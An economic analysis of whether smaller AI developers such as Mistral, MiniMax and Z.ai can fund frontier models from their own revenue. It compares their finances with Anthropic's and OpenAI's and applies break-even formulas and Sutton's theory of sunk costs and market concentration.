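Mistral's revenue trend is less discouraging when compared with OpenAI's. OpenAI's quarterly revenue nearly tripled in the year to September 2026. Mistral's planned growth over ten months is equivalent to 2.9 times a year, so the ratio between the two companies' revenues would stay about the same. If OpenAI's run rate remains at $50 billion, Mistral will begin to catch up, though OpenAI's revenue is 52 times as large.

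Anthropic's revenue was also small until recently. Its sales averaged $32 million a month over 2024 and about $124 million a month in the first quarter of 2025. It therefore probably passed Mistral's December 2026 target of $80 million a month around the end of 2024, which puts Mistral roughly two years behind in revenue. Few companies have ever grown as Anthropic did in the following two years, and to match that growth Mistral would have to compete for customers Anthropic already has.

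A smaller developer would halve the ratio of a larger one's revenue to its own in two years if its yearly growth factor were √2, or about 1.41, times the larger one's. If Anthropic's sales stopped growing, Mistral would need to grow by 41% a year, from $960 million to $1.9 billion over the two years. If Anthropic's sales doubled every year, Mistral would need to multiply its sales by 2.8 a year and reach $7.7 billion. If Anthropic's sales tripled every year, Mistral would need to multiply its sales by 4.2 a year and reach $17 billion.

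Mistral's planned growth for 2026 would just be enough in the case where Anthropic's revenue doubles. That case is plausible because Anthropic's growth has to slow a great deal. Its revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, and two more years at that pace would bring its annual sales to about $1.7 trillion, a few times those of the largest companies in the world. But Mistral's growth would probably slow too, as growth usually does once a company has signed up its most willing customers.

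The revenue ratio is an imperfect guide to whether a company can pay for a model. If Anthropic's revenue doubles, Mistral could fail to halve the gap and still have several billion dollars in annual revenue, which would pay for research compute that it cannot afford now. But if leading developers spend their extra revenue on larger models, staying near them will cost more.

### Who the customers are

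Anthropic's growth has come mainly from existing customers. Its net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September 2026, meaning that customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much as they had then. Total quarterly revenue rose a little over twelvefold over the same period, so roughly three quarters of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who had signed up at least a year earlier.

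The number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900. The count covers "organisations and prosumers" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*), so some of these customers are individuals. More than 1,900 customers paid at least $1 million.

Nolan reports that five customers supplied about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They spent $8.3 billion in total, an average of $1.7 billion each, which is well over Mistral's sales target for a full year. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue also passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for users. Anthropic lists its dependence on a few large customers among the risks to its business. A smaller developer that won one customer of this size would more than double its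 sales, but might then depend on that customer far more heavily than Anthropic depends on any of its own.

OpenAI sells more to individuals, through ChatGPT. *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports that consumers and businesses both spent less in October and November 2026 than OpenAI had expected. Advertising revenue from ChatGPT had nevertheless reached $3 billion a year, three times Mistral's target for total revenue. A smaller developer would struggle to copy this, because advertisers pay for a large audience. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has also cut its prices aggressively. This puts pressure on any rival that competes mainly on price.

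In the first nine months of 2025, around 70% of MiniMax's revenue came from its own consumer apps, chiefly Talkie, where users chat with invented characters, and the video generator Hailuo. A similar share came from outside mainland China. By contrast, Z.ai earned more than four fifths of its revenue in the first half of 2025 by installing models on customers' own machines, mostly for Chinese companies and public institutions. Such projects can be large, but each new customer needs installation work, so sales cannot grow the way metered usage does when a customer's programmers use the model more.

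Cohere also concentrates on organisations that want to keep their data in their own systems, and Mistral has moved the same way. According to 24matins, Mistral earns its money mainly by deploying its models and agents on its clients' infrastructure. Its partners include the French army, the telecoms company Orange, the carmaker Stellantis and the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML. It also has a programme for public services. Its assistant, Vibe, is far less well known than ChatGPT.

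Mistral's home market protects it less than its pitch to Europeans suggests. People at Station F, the large start-up campus in Paris, say Anthropic's Claude models are more popular there than Mistral's. Start-ups can change supplier easily and have little reason to care where a model comes from. Banks, armies and ministries care more, but there are fewer of them. Mistral hopes to reach revenue of $960 million a year by December. If its 125 or so enterprise clients alone supplied that, each would have to pay an average of $7.7 million, close to what Anthropic's 250 or so largest accounts pay. To reach its target, Mistral must find many more clients, persuade its present ones to spend like Anthropic's biggest, or earn a good part of the money elsewhere, for instance by renting out computing capacity.

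## How much revenue it takes to pay for the next model

Suppose Mistral reaches its target of $960 million a year. It can fund itself only if the money left after serving customers, paying staff and meeting its other costs covers next year's research compute:

revenue × serving margin − staff and other costs ≥ next year's research compute

Solving for revenue gives the break-even point:

break-even revenue = (next year's research compute + staff and other costs) ÷ serving margin

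A developer that spends $1 billion on research compute and $0.3 billion on everything else, and keeps half of each dollar of sales after direct costs, needs $2.6 billion of revenue ($1.3 billion ÷ 0.5). That is 2.7 times Mistral's target. The $1 billion is within the range of $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion for a model with a $140 million final training run.

At a 50% margin, every extra dollar of research takes two extra dollars of sales. The table keeps other costs at $0.3 billion.

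| Serving margin | Break-even revenue with $1 billion of research | With $2 billion | With $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $3.3 billion | $5.8 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 50% | $2.6 billion | $4.6 billion | $6.6 billion |
| 70% | $1.9 billion | $3.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that training costs have been growing 3.5-fold a year. A company whose research budget grew that fast would move from the first column of results to the last in less than a year.

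The margin matters almost as much as the research budget, and competitors can push it down. If a developer with a 50% margin cuts its prices by 10% and sells the same amount, its revenue falls from $100 to $90 while its serving costs stay at $50. That leaves $40 for research and salaries instead of $50, a fifth less. Even Anthropic lost about $600 million in revenue to lower prices on new models and contract discounts between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

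The formula is simpler than a real set of accounts. It ignores taxes and equipment purchases, and some of the "other" costs, such as sales staff, grow with revenue. It also requires this year's sales to pay for next year's research. A company whose sales are growing quickly can fail that test and still pay its bills, because next year's revenue will also help cover the research.

### Spending and losses at each company

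Headline losses are a poor measure of what these companies spend on their business. Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was $42 billion, but Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, explains that $34 billion of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. As its valuation rose, the notes became worth more to their holders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though Anthropic paid out no cash. Its operating loss, which excludes the charge, was more than $8 billion, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*.

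Sources give two figures for OpenAI's 2025 loss. The technology writer Ed Zitron, who saw the audited accounts, put the total loss at about $38.5 billion in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) uses the $21 billion gap between revenue and operating costs, which is the better figure for estimating how much revenue it takes to pay for the next model.

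The table below uses operating results throughout. The compute figures for Anthropic in 2025 and for OpenAI are estimates, which the following sections explain. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai cover part of a year.

| Company and period | Revenue | All compute | Research compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | nearly $4.6 billion | about $7.4 billion | about $4.1 billion | loss above $8 billion |
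| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | probably about $6 billion | loss of $0.7 billion |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | about $6.6 billion, if the split did not change | loss of $0.6 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | about $17 billion | about $8 billion | loss of $21 billion |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | about $10 billion | about $12.5 billion | about $6 billion | loss of $10.9 billion to $13.5 billion |
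| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $53 million | $180 million | $142 million | loss of $261 million |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $27 million | $192 million | $183 million | loss of $285 million |

### Anthropic came close to covering its costs

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. By You's calculation, this spending has since grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The figures in Anthropic's prospectus add up to about $7.4 billion for 2025. Epoch AI, working from press reports before the prospectus came out, had estimated $6.8 billion, including $4.1 billion for research.

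Sales then grew much faster than compute spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its revenue was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier.

Anthropic made an operating profit in only one of seven quarters, the second quarter, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Tully puts that quarter's revenue at $11.6 billion and its compute spending at $5.6 billion. The amended prospectus gives matching figures, with revenue of $11.555 billion and compute at 48% of it. Anthropic spent about $5 billion more on staff, sales, the cloud companies' cut and everything else, which left an operating profit of just under $1 billion.

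The serving margin depends on how much compute went to serving customers. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), most of the first half's compute went to research and less than a third to serving customers. A third of the $8.945 billion compute cost is $3.0 billion, or 18% of revenue, so Anthropic's margin was at least 82% if compute is the only direct cost. Including the cloud marketplaces' cut lowers the margin, because Anthropic books it as an expense and it also rises with sales.

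If the remaining two thirds of the compute was all research, the half-year's sums are:

- revenue of $16.3 billion, less $3.0 billion for serving, leaves $13.3 billion;
- staff and other costs take $8.0 billion, leaving $5.3 billion;
- research compute cost $6.0 billion, so Anthropic was $0.7 billion short.

Break-even revenue for those six months was about $17.1 billion, only 5% more than Anthropic's actual revenue. But Anthropic fell far short on the strict version of the test. The $5.3 billion it had left in the first half before paying for research would not quite have covered research in the third quarter alone, if research again took two thirds of the compute. Anthropic could keep spending because its sales in the third quarter were higher than in the whole first half.

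Anthropic's compute spending jumped to $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Rijo attributes the quarter's $567 million operating loss to $5 billion of expensive short-notice capacity, so Anthropic would have broken even if that capacity had cost about 11% less. The quarter's results also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

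Whether Anthropic covers its own costs depends on how one treats share awards and other non-cash charges. Tully finds a profit of $1.62 billion for the first half without them, while the standard accounts show a loss of $693 million. Nolan gives the company's adjusted margin as 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. Paying employees in shares saves cash, but it works only while employees expect the shares to be valuable, and existing shareholders bear the cost through a smaller stake. It is closer to outside funding than to profit. A smaller developer with less sought-after shares would have to pay more of its staff costs in cash.

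### OpenAI is much further from it

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, half of it for research.

Revenue has not kept up. OpenAI's operating loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and more than $10.9 billion in the third, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). It lost as much in those two quarters as in all of 2025. The Financial Times put the third-quarter loss at $13.5 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). Both third-quarter figures come from private disclosures, and OpenAI has not published accounts that would show which is correct.

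With the lower loss, OpenAI's costs in the third quarter were about $21 billion on revenue of $10 billion. If it spent a quarter of its yearly compute budget in those three months, or $12.5 billion, and again split it evenly between research and inference, its other costs were $8.4 billion and its serving margin was 37.5%. At that margin, OpenAI would need revenue of $39 billion a quarter to cover research and other costs, almost four times its actual revenue.

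That break-even estimate is probably too high. OpenAI serves around a billion people, many of whom pay nothing, and the cost of serving these free users does not rise when a paying customer signs up. If half of its inference goes to people who don't pay, that half is a fixed cost, the margin on paying customers rises to 69%, and the break-even point drops to about $26 billion a quarter. OpenAI's run rate of $50 billion a year is $12.5 billion a quarter, so it would still have to double its sales without spending more on research to break even.

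OpenAI does not seem to expect its revenue to cover its spending soon. It is on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which cites people familiar with its finances. The company stays at the frontier because investors cover the shortfall.

### MiniMax and Z.ai spent far more than they earned

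The documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published for their Hong Kong listings give the fullest account of a smaller developer's costs. Epoch AI used them to divide each company's spending into four parts. It did the same for Anthropic using press reports, but could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 (projected) | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
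|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Compute made up 57% of MiniMax's spending, 62% of Z.ai's and 70% of Anthropic's. Almost all of Z.ai's compute spending went to research, so the company could not have saved much by serving its customers more cheaply.

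Anthropic's expenses were 2.2 times its revenue in the table, or about 2.7 times using the larger operating loss in its prospectus. MiniMax's were 5.9 times its revenue, and Z.ai's were 11.6 times. Epoch AI's summary of the same data, *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, puts expenses at two to three times revenue at all three companies, which is right only for Anthropic.

MiniMax's serving margin was about 28%, counting only inference compute as a direct cost. Its research, staff and other costs came to $276 million in nine months. To cover them at that margin, it would have needed $975 million of revenue, eighteen times its actual revenue, or $1.3 billion over a full year. Some of the "other" costs may be app marketing, which MiniMax could cut, but even with no "other" costs it would need more than $0.8 billion a year.

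Z.ai's margin looks better, at 67%, because customers who run its models on their own machines don't use its chips. But installing those models takes staff time, which should count as a direct cost. Z.ai would need $0.9 billion in annual revenue to break even at a 67% margin, or $1.2 billion at 50%. Its revenue for all of 2025 was about $100 million, so it would have needed nine to twelve times as much, assuming its costs continued at the pace of the first half.

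Z.ai and MiniMax each needed around $1 billion of revenue a year to support research budgets far below OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in six months, or about $370 million a year. Denain and Wu count $216 million for the year to June 2025, so either Z.ai sharply increased its spending in early 2025 or the two figures include different things. For MiniMax, the two sources give between $140 million and $190 million a year.

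Growth could close gaps of this size, but only if sales grow faster than costs. The time it takes is:

years to break even = ln(shortfall) ÷ ln(yearly growth in revenue ÷ yearly growth in break-even revenue)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the shortfall is break-even revenue divided by actual revenue. MiniMax's shortfall was 18, and its sales grew by a factor of 2.6 in 2025. At that rate it would break even in three years if its costs stayed flat, in just over five if they rose by half each year, and in eleven if they doubled each year. If costs also grew by a factor of 2.6 each year, it would never break even. According to Epoch AI's summary, both Chinese companies say they do not expect to be profitable for the foreseeable future.

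### Why Anthropic's sales caught up with its costs

Anthropic's finances improved from a starting point much like that of the two Chinese companies. If its compute spending followed the fourfold trend, it spent about $1.7 billion on compute in 2024 and had revenue of about $380 million, or $4.60 of compute for each dollar of revenue. MiniMax spent $3.40 per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $7.10 in the first half.

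Anthropic's revenue then grew far faster than either Chinese company's, and its margin improved too. Epoch AI's table lists serving costs at 60% of revenue in 2025, while compute for customers was less than 18% of revenue in the first half of 2026. The two measures may not cover exactly the same costs, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Cheaper serving and a shift towards more expensive models could both have contributed.

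In 2025 Anthropic needed roughly $24 billion of revenue to cover its costs and took in less than $5 billion. By the first half of 2026 its research, staff and other costs were running at nearly three times the 2025 level, but the revenue it needed had risen only to about $34 billion a year, because it kept about twice as much of each dollar of revenue. Its actual revenue had risen sevenfold, to nearly $33 billion a year.

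Anthropic could afford to lose more than $8 billion in 2025, about 25 times everything MiniMax spent in nine months. MiniMax could not have taken a loss that large, however promising its models were.

Anthropic's products probably mattered as much. Landymore credits its coding tools with winning the corporate market, and programmers who pay by usage can spend more each month without a new contract. They can also leave easily. Mowshowitz partly blames slower third-quarter growth on a period when Claude models compared poorly with rivals in everyday use. If he is right, Anthropic's revenue depends on having one of the best models at the time, and a developer that plans to stay a year behind should not expect its sales to grow as Anthropic's did.

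One company is weak evidence for any of this. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, faster than either Chinese company's. It still lost $21 billion because it also raised its spending.

### What Mistral would need

Mistral is a private company, so any estimate of its break-even point rests on assumed costs. The three cases below use these assumptions:

- Research compute is $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion a year, enough for one model a year with a final run of about $140 million.
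- Staff and other costs are $0.2 billion to $0.4 billion. A thousand employees at $300,000 each, including taxes and office costs, would cost $0.3 billion.
- The serving margin is 40% to 70%. The top of the range suits a company whose customers run its models on their own machines. The bottom is about what Anthropic had in 2025, and Mistral could fall that low if it earns much of its revenue by renting out chips.
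- Mistral reaches its target of $80 million a month in December 2026, and its research budget stays the same afterwards.

| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Staff and other costs | $0.2 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Serving margin | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| Break-even revenue | $1.1 billion | $2.6 billion | $4.5 billion |
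| Multiple of the December target | 1.2 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Time to get there if sales grow 2.9 times a year | 2 months | 11 months | 17 months |
| Time to get there if sales grow 1.5 times a year | 5 months | 29 months | 46 months |

The growth rate of 2.9 times a year comes from Mistral's plan for 2026. In the middle case, Mistral could pay for a new model each year from its own sales by the end of 2027, a much better prospect than its revenue, about 1/84 of Anthropic's, would suggest.

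The main weakness of this estimate is that it assumes a constant research budget. If Mistral has to double that budget to keep pace with the leaders, break-even revenue in the middle case rises to $4.6 billion, and reaching it takes 18 months instead of 11 at the planned growth rate. The favourable case is also hard to believe in full, because it combines the cheapest research with a margin Mistral may not have and leaves little money for the sales staff it would need to find more customers.

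The same calculation gives the research budget that Mistral's sales would support in 2027. If sales stay at the December level, revenue is $960 million, and the middle case leaves $180 million for research after other costs. If sales keep growing at the planned rate, revenue is about $1.8 billion and the middle case leaves $600 million. That growth would leave almost $1.1 billion with the favourable margin and costs, while flat sales with the unfavourable margin and costs would leave nothing.

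Cohere is in a weaker position. Its revenue was running at $240 million a year at the end of 2025, and a 70% margin on that leaves $168 million before salaries. At the example's prices, that would cover one final training run of 10^26 operations and leave almost nothing for related experiments.

### Research budgets side by side

Mistral can also spend the €3 billion it raised in September 2026. Spread over three years, that adds a little over $1 billion a year. Together with the middle case for its own sales, Mistral would have about $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion a year for research. This assumes the whole round goes to research compute rather than to data centres for customers or operating losses.

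Anthropic was spending on research compute at a rate of about $26 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, if research's share of its compute was the same as in the first half. OpenAI would spend about $25 billion for the year if half of its compute went to research. Mistral would therefore have between a fifteenth and a twentieth of what either company spends. MiniMax and Z.ai, going by their 2025 budgets, would have less than a sixtieth.

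In 2025, too, the gap in spending on research compute was smaller than the gap in revenue. Anthropic's revenue was 58 times MiniMax's and 45 times Z.ai's, but it spent only 22 to 29 times as much on research compute as MiniMax and about 11 times as much as Z.ai. Smaller developers narrowed the gap by spending several times their revenue on research, which they could do only with investors' money.

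Because chips improve, a given budget also buys more computing each year. Epoch AI puts the improvement in performance per dollar at 49% a year. If that trend continues and rental prices follow it, $1.5 billion in 2027 would buy about as much computing as the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. On these assumptions, Mistral would have about as much research computing in 2027 as OpenAI had three years earlier. It could also use everything the field had published since then, but its competitors would have used far more computing.

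## Why a fixed cost favours large sellers, and where that argument fails

A fixed cost, such as research compute, does not change with sales, so it is a smaller share of revenue for a company that sells more. A $1 billion model equals 10% of annual revenue for a seller with $10 billion a year, and 200% for a seller with $0.5 billion.

Suppose each seller also spends 50 cents to serve each dollar of sales. The large seller's total cost is then 60 cents per dollar of sales, and the small seller's is $2.50. The large seller could cut its prices by up to 40% without losing money, even if it gained no customers. The small seller already loses money at current prices.

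Most of a model's cost is also sunk, meaning the developer can't recover it by leaving the business. It can resell its chips, but nobody pays much for an outdated model. Sunk costs discourage new companies from entering a market, but they can keep existing ones from leaving. Once a company has paid for its model, it does better to sell at any price above the cost of serving than to close. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* covers 31 chemical products and finds that a higher ratio of sunk to running costs was associated with more producers, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. But a chemical plant can last for decades, while a model goes out of date in months, so an AI developer soon has to decide whether to pay for a new one.

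### Why a growing market may not make room for more firms

AI sales are growing fast, but a growing market does not always make room for more firms. The economist John Sutton, of the London School of Economics, worked out when it does. Sutton (1991), *Sunk costs and market structure*, used two-stage models, which Stewart describes in a review of the book, *Sunk Cost and Market Structure*. Firms first decide whether to enter and pay the sunk cost, then compete on price.

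In some industries, technology sets the cost of entry and a firm gains nothing by spending more. Suppose that N identical firms each pay F to enter, and that customers spend S in total. In a standard textbook model, each firm earns S ÷ N² before the entry cost. Firms keep entering until that profit only just covers F, so:

N = √(S ÷ F)

With an entry cost of $1 billion, a $25 billion market supports five firms and a $100 billion market supports ten. The number of firms rises more slowly than the market because extra competitors push prices down, but it keeps rising.

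In other industries, a firm can improve its product by spending more up front, and buyers move to the better product. Sutton calls these costs endogenous, because competition determines how large they are. Outspending rivals earns more in a bigger market, so spending rises as the market grows, which keeps out new firms that the larger market could otherwise have supported.

Ellickson (2000), in *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, sets out the formal result. Assume that a firm spending K times as much as any rival earns a profit, before that spending, of at least a fraction δ of the whole market's sales. Let C be the largest firm's market share. The argument then runs:

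- No firm can spend more than its own sales without losing money, so the biggest spender's outlay F is at most C × S.
- An outsider that spent K × F would earn at least δ × S.
- If no outsider finds this worthwhile, δ × S is at most K × F, and therefore at most K × C × S.
- Dividing by K × S gives C ≥ δ ÷ K.

The largest firm's minimum share doesn't depend on the size of the market. If K is 2 and δ is 0.3, that share is 15% of sales. If the largest firm had only 10% of a $100 billion market, no firm could have spent more than $10 billion without losing money. An outsider could then spend twice that, $20 billion, and take 30% of sales, or $30 billion. In a $1 trillion market, every dollar figure is ten times larger and the minimum share is still 15%.

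The evidence comes mostly from older industries. Sutton studied twenty food and drink markets in six countries, and a separate test supported most of his predictions (Robinson and Chiang 1996, *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*). Ellickson compared American supermarkets, which compete by building larger stores with more products, with small grocery shops, which compete mainly on location. The four biggest supermarket firms together kept at least about 30% of sales, however large the city. For small grocers, the minimum fell below 10%. The supermarket figure was about the same in 1972 and 1998.

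Small grocers did not disappear, however. Sutton's result sets a minimum size for the largest firm but allows any number of small firms around it, provided they compete on something other than quality. A smaller AI developer could survive in the same way, though probably not with a frontier model. The result also depends on buyers switching to better products. If most buyers stop caring about quality once a model is good enough, δ is small and so is the minimum size of the largest firm.

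### The argument applied to AI, premise by premise

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several could. They expected strong competition among less capable models. Their revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), kept most of the reasoning but described a much more competitive market.

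The argument depends on models being expensive to train and cheap to run. Training is still expensive, but running a model is not always cheap. OpenAI spent about two thirds of its revenue on inference in late 2025, while Anthropic spent at most 18% in the first half of 2026. High serving costs shrink the advantage of size. If the large seller in the opening example spent 67 cents instead of 50 on serving each dollar of sales, it could cut prices by only 23% before losing money.

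Vipra and Korinek add that one model can do many jobs, from planning holidays to checking code, so a single company can serve many industries more cheaply than separate specialists can. But many of those jobs do not need the best model. A company that sorts customer emails gains little from a model that can also write an operating system. Vipra and Korinek allow for this, and expect a few firms to set prices for leading models while others compete for the remaining demand.

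Many developers compete for that remaining demand. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Eight developers have a model that offers the best quality at its price, up from two developers three years earlier. Most of the 47 therefore sell models that buyers could improve on elsewhere for the same price. The leading developers also sell smaller, cheaper models.

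Scarce inputs also favour large sellers. Chips, data and experienced researchers are harder to get at the frontier than behind it. Researchers prefer employers with plenty of chips, so a newcomer has to pay extra to attract them. Korinek and Vipra's own counterexample is xAI, which had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months of its founding in March 2023. They took this as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough, but that does little to help a developer with less money, such as Mistral.

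Vipra and Korinek also expected early leaders to have an advantage, though only if they kept investing heavily. When they wrote in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of other models. By November 2024, sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a public ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. OpenAI's newest model would have beaten Google's second-placed model only about 55% of the time. The OECD finds that developers now hold a place on its quality-and-price frontier for only a few months.

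Buyers can also use several models at once, sending difficult programming work to one and routine text to another. This is easier for a business that pays by usage than for a person with a flat subscription, who needs a second subscription to use a second service. Using several models lets a small developer win some of a customer's work, but it does not guarantee a large share. Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending about ninefold in a year, even though they were free to buy from others.

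The lead changed hands mostly among rich companies. The OECD notes that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China, so Mistral and Cohere have not yet reached the frontier, despite the competition there.

In their revised paper, Korinek and Vipra note that rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, while market growth increases it. They could not tell which would be faster. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined quarterly revenue rose roughly 5.6-fold in the year to September 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. In the simple formula for N, that would leave room for about a quarter more firms. But the formula assumes that firms are equal and that none of them chooses the entry cost. If the leaders spend their new revenue on better models, they raise that cost and can quickly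 remove the extra room.

Some smaller developers had already given up by then. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think that awareness of rising costs played an important role in all three deals.

Their newest concern is that better models speed up the research behind the next ones, so a leader could pull further ahead with each generation. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core strategy is to use AI to improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Smaller developers can buy some of the same tools, but only the versions the leaders choose to sell.

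Even if the market concentrates, a high market share alone is poor evidence that small firms cannot compete. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, points out that shares are misleading when they cover too broad a market. For example, Mistral's tiny share of worldwide AI sales is a weak guide to its chances of selling to a European ministry that wants to run a model on its own machines.

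### Whether a model earns back its cost in time

A fixed cost is easier to bear if the product sells for many years. Dario Amodei argues that each of a developer's models can be profitable even while the company loses money, because it is already paying for a much more expensive successor. In his example, a model costs $100 million to train and brings in $200 million, and each new model costs ten times as much as the last.

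| Year | Revenue from the current model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $0.1 billion | loss of $0.1 billion |
| 2 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | loss of $0.8 billion |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | loss of $8 billion |

The example leaves out the cost of serving. At a 50% serving margin, a model that brings in twice its training cost only breaks even. More generally, a developer can pay for the next model itself if:

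profit from the current model before research ÷ its research cost ≥ next model's research cost ÷ current model's research cost

If research costs stop growing, the right-hand side is 1, and each model only has to earn back its cost. If they grow tenfold, each model must earn back ten times its cost. Amodei also considers the case where a bigger model brings no extra sales, which would leave the company with one large loss before it returned to its earlier size.

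Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, tested the argument on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI does not publish financial results for each model, so the researchers counted everything the company sold between the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December. They estimated costs from press reports, staff numbers and salary filings, then tried many plausible combinations of the uncertain figures.

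OpenAI's revenue over the four months was about $6 billion. Inference cost $4 billion, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. Non-research staff, marketing and offices cost about $1.7 billion more, so OpenAI roughly broke even before counting research and the fifth of revenue it reportedly owed Microsoft. Research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release cost about $5 billion, and the gross profit covered only 40% of it. At the same monthly gross profit, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to cover it all, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

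Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of four months of research is somewhat arbitrary. Work on GPT-5 began earlier, and some of what OpenAI learned will help later models. OpenAI also spent 40% to 50% of its inference budget on free users, many of whom may pay later. The study is a fair test of one model at one company, but its result does not apply to Anthropic in 2026.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had $5.3 billion left before paying for research compute, more than the roughly $4.1 billion that research compute cost it in all of 2025. The comparison is loose because some of the models on sale came from research done in early 2026. At the first-half rate, a full year would leave about 2.6 times the 2025 research cost, while research spending was running at 2.9 times its 2025 level. Amodei's argument therefore held for Anthropic, which fell only slightly short of paying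 for the next generation as well.

After paying for inference in 2025, the small Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each had enough revenue left to cover only about a tenth of their spending on research compute, before staff costs. To make up the difference, a model would have to stay on sale for years or sell far better than its predecessors.

Smaller developers can still shorten the time leaders have to profit from their models. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* argues that if, after six months, an open model matches one that cost $10 billion, the leader may never double its money. The company that releases the open model may not earn much either, because anyone can run it.

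### What price competition does to leaders and followers

When two companies sell the same thing, each gains by undercutting the other until the price covers only the cost of serving the next customer, leaving nothing towards either company's fixed cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market was close to it in late 2024. OpenAI had cut its price for a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months.

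Prices kept falling, with the OECD's quality-adjusted price index down nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. But developers' costs fall too, so low prices don't necessarily mean thin margins. Anthropic could not have earned a margin of at least 82% on compute in the first half of 2026 if customers saw its models as interchangeable with cheaper ones.

Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) argues that subsidised prices cannot last, because investors in listed companies will demand profits. If the leading developers raised prices, smaller ones could raise their own or win customers by staying cheap. But the leaders would have to give up market share for profit, and OpenAI was still cutting prices in autumn 2026.

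A long price war would take away the leaders' margins, which weakens the claim that size guarantees survival, but it would not make room for followers. In Sutton's framework, tougher price competition leaves fewer firms, since each needs more sales to recover the same fixed cost. Under pure Bertrand competition, with identical products, at most one firm could cover any fixed cost. A small developer would run out of money before the leaders did, unless its customers paid for control of their data or for a local supplier and did not compare prices closely.

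### How safe size makes a leader

In November 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases. According to EconoTimes, the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. Most of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045, beyond any reliable forecast of demand.

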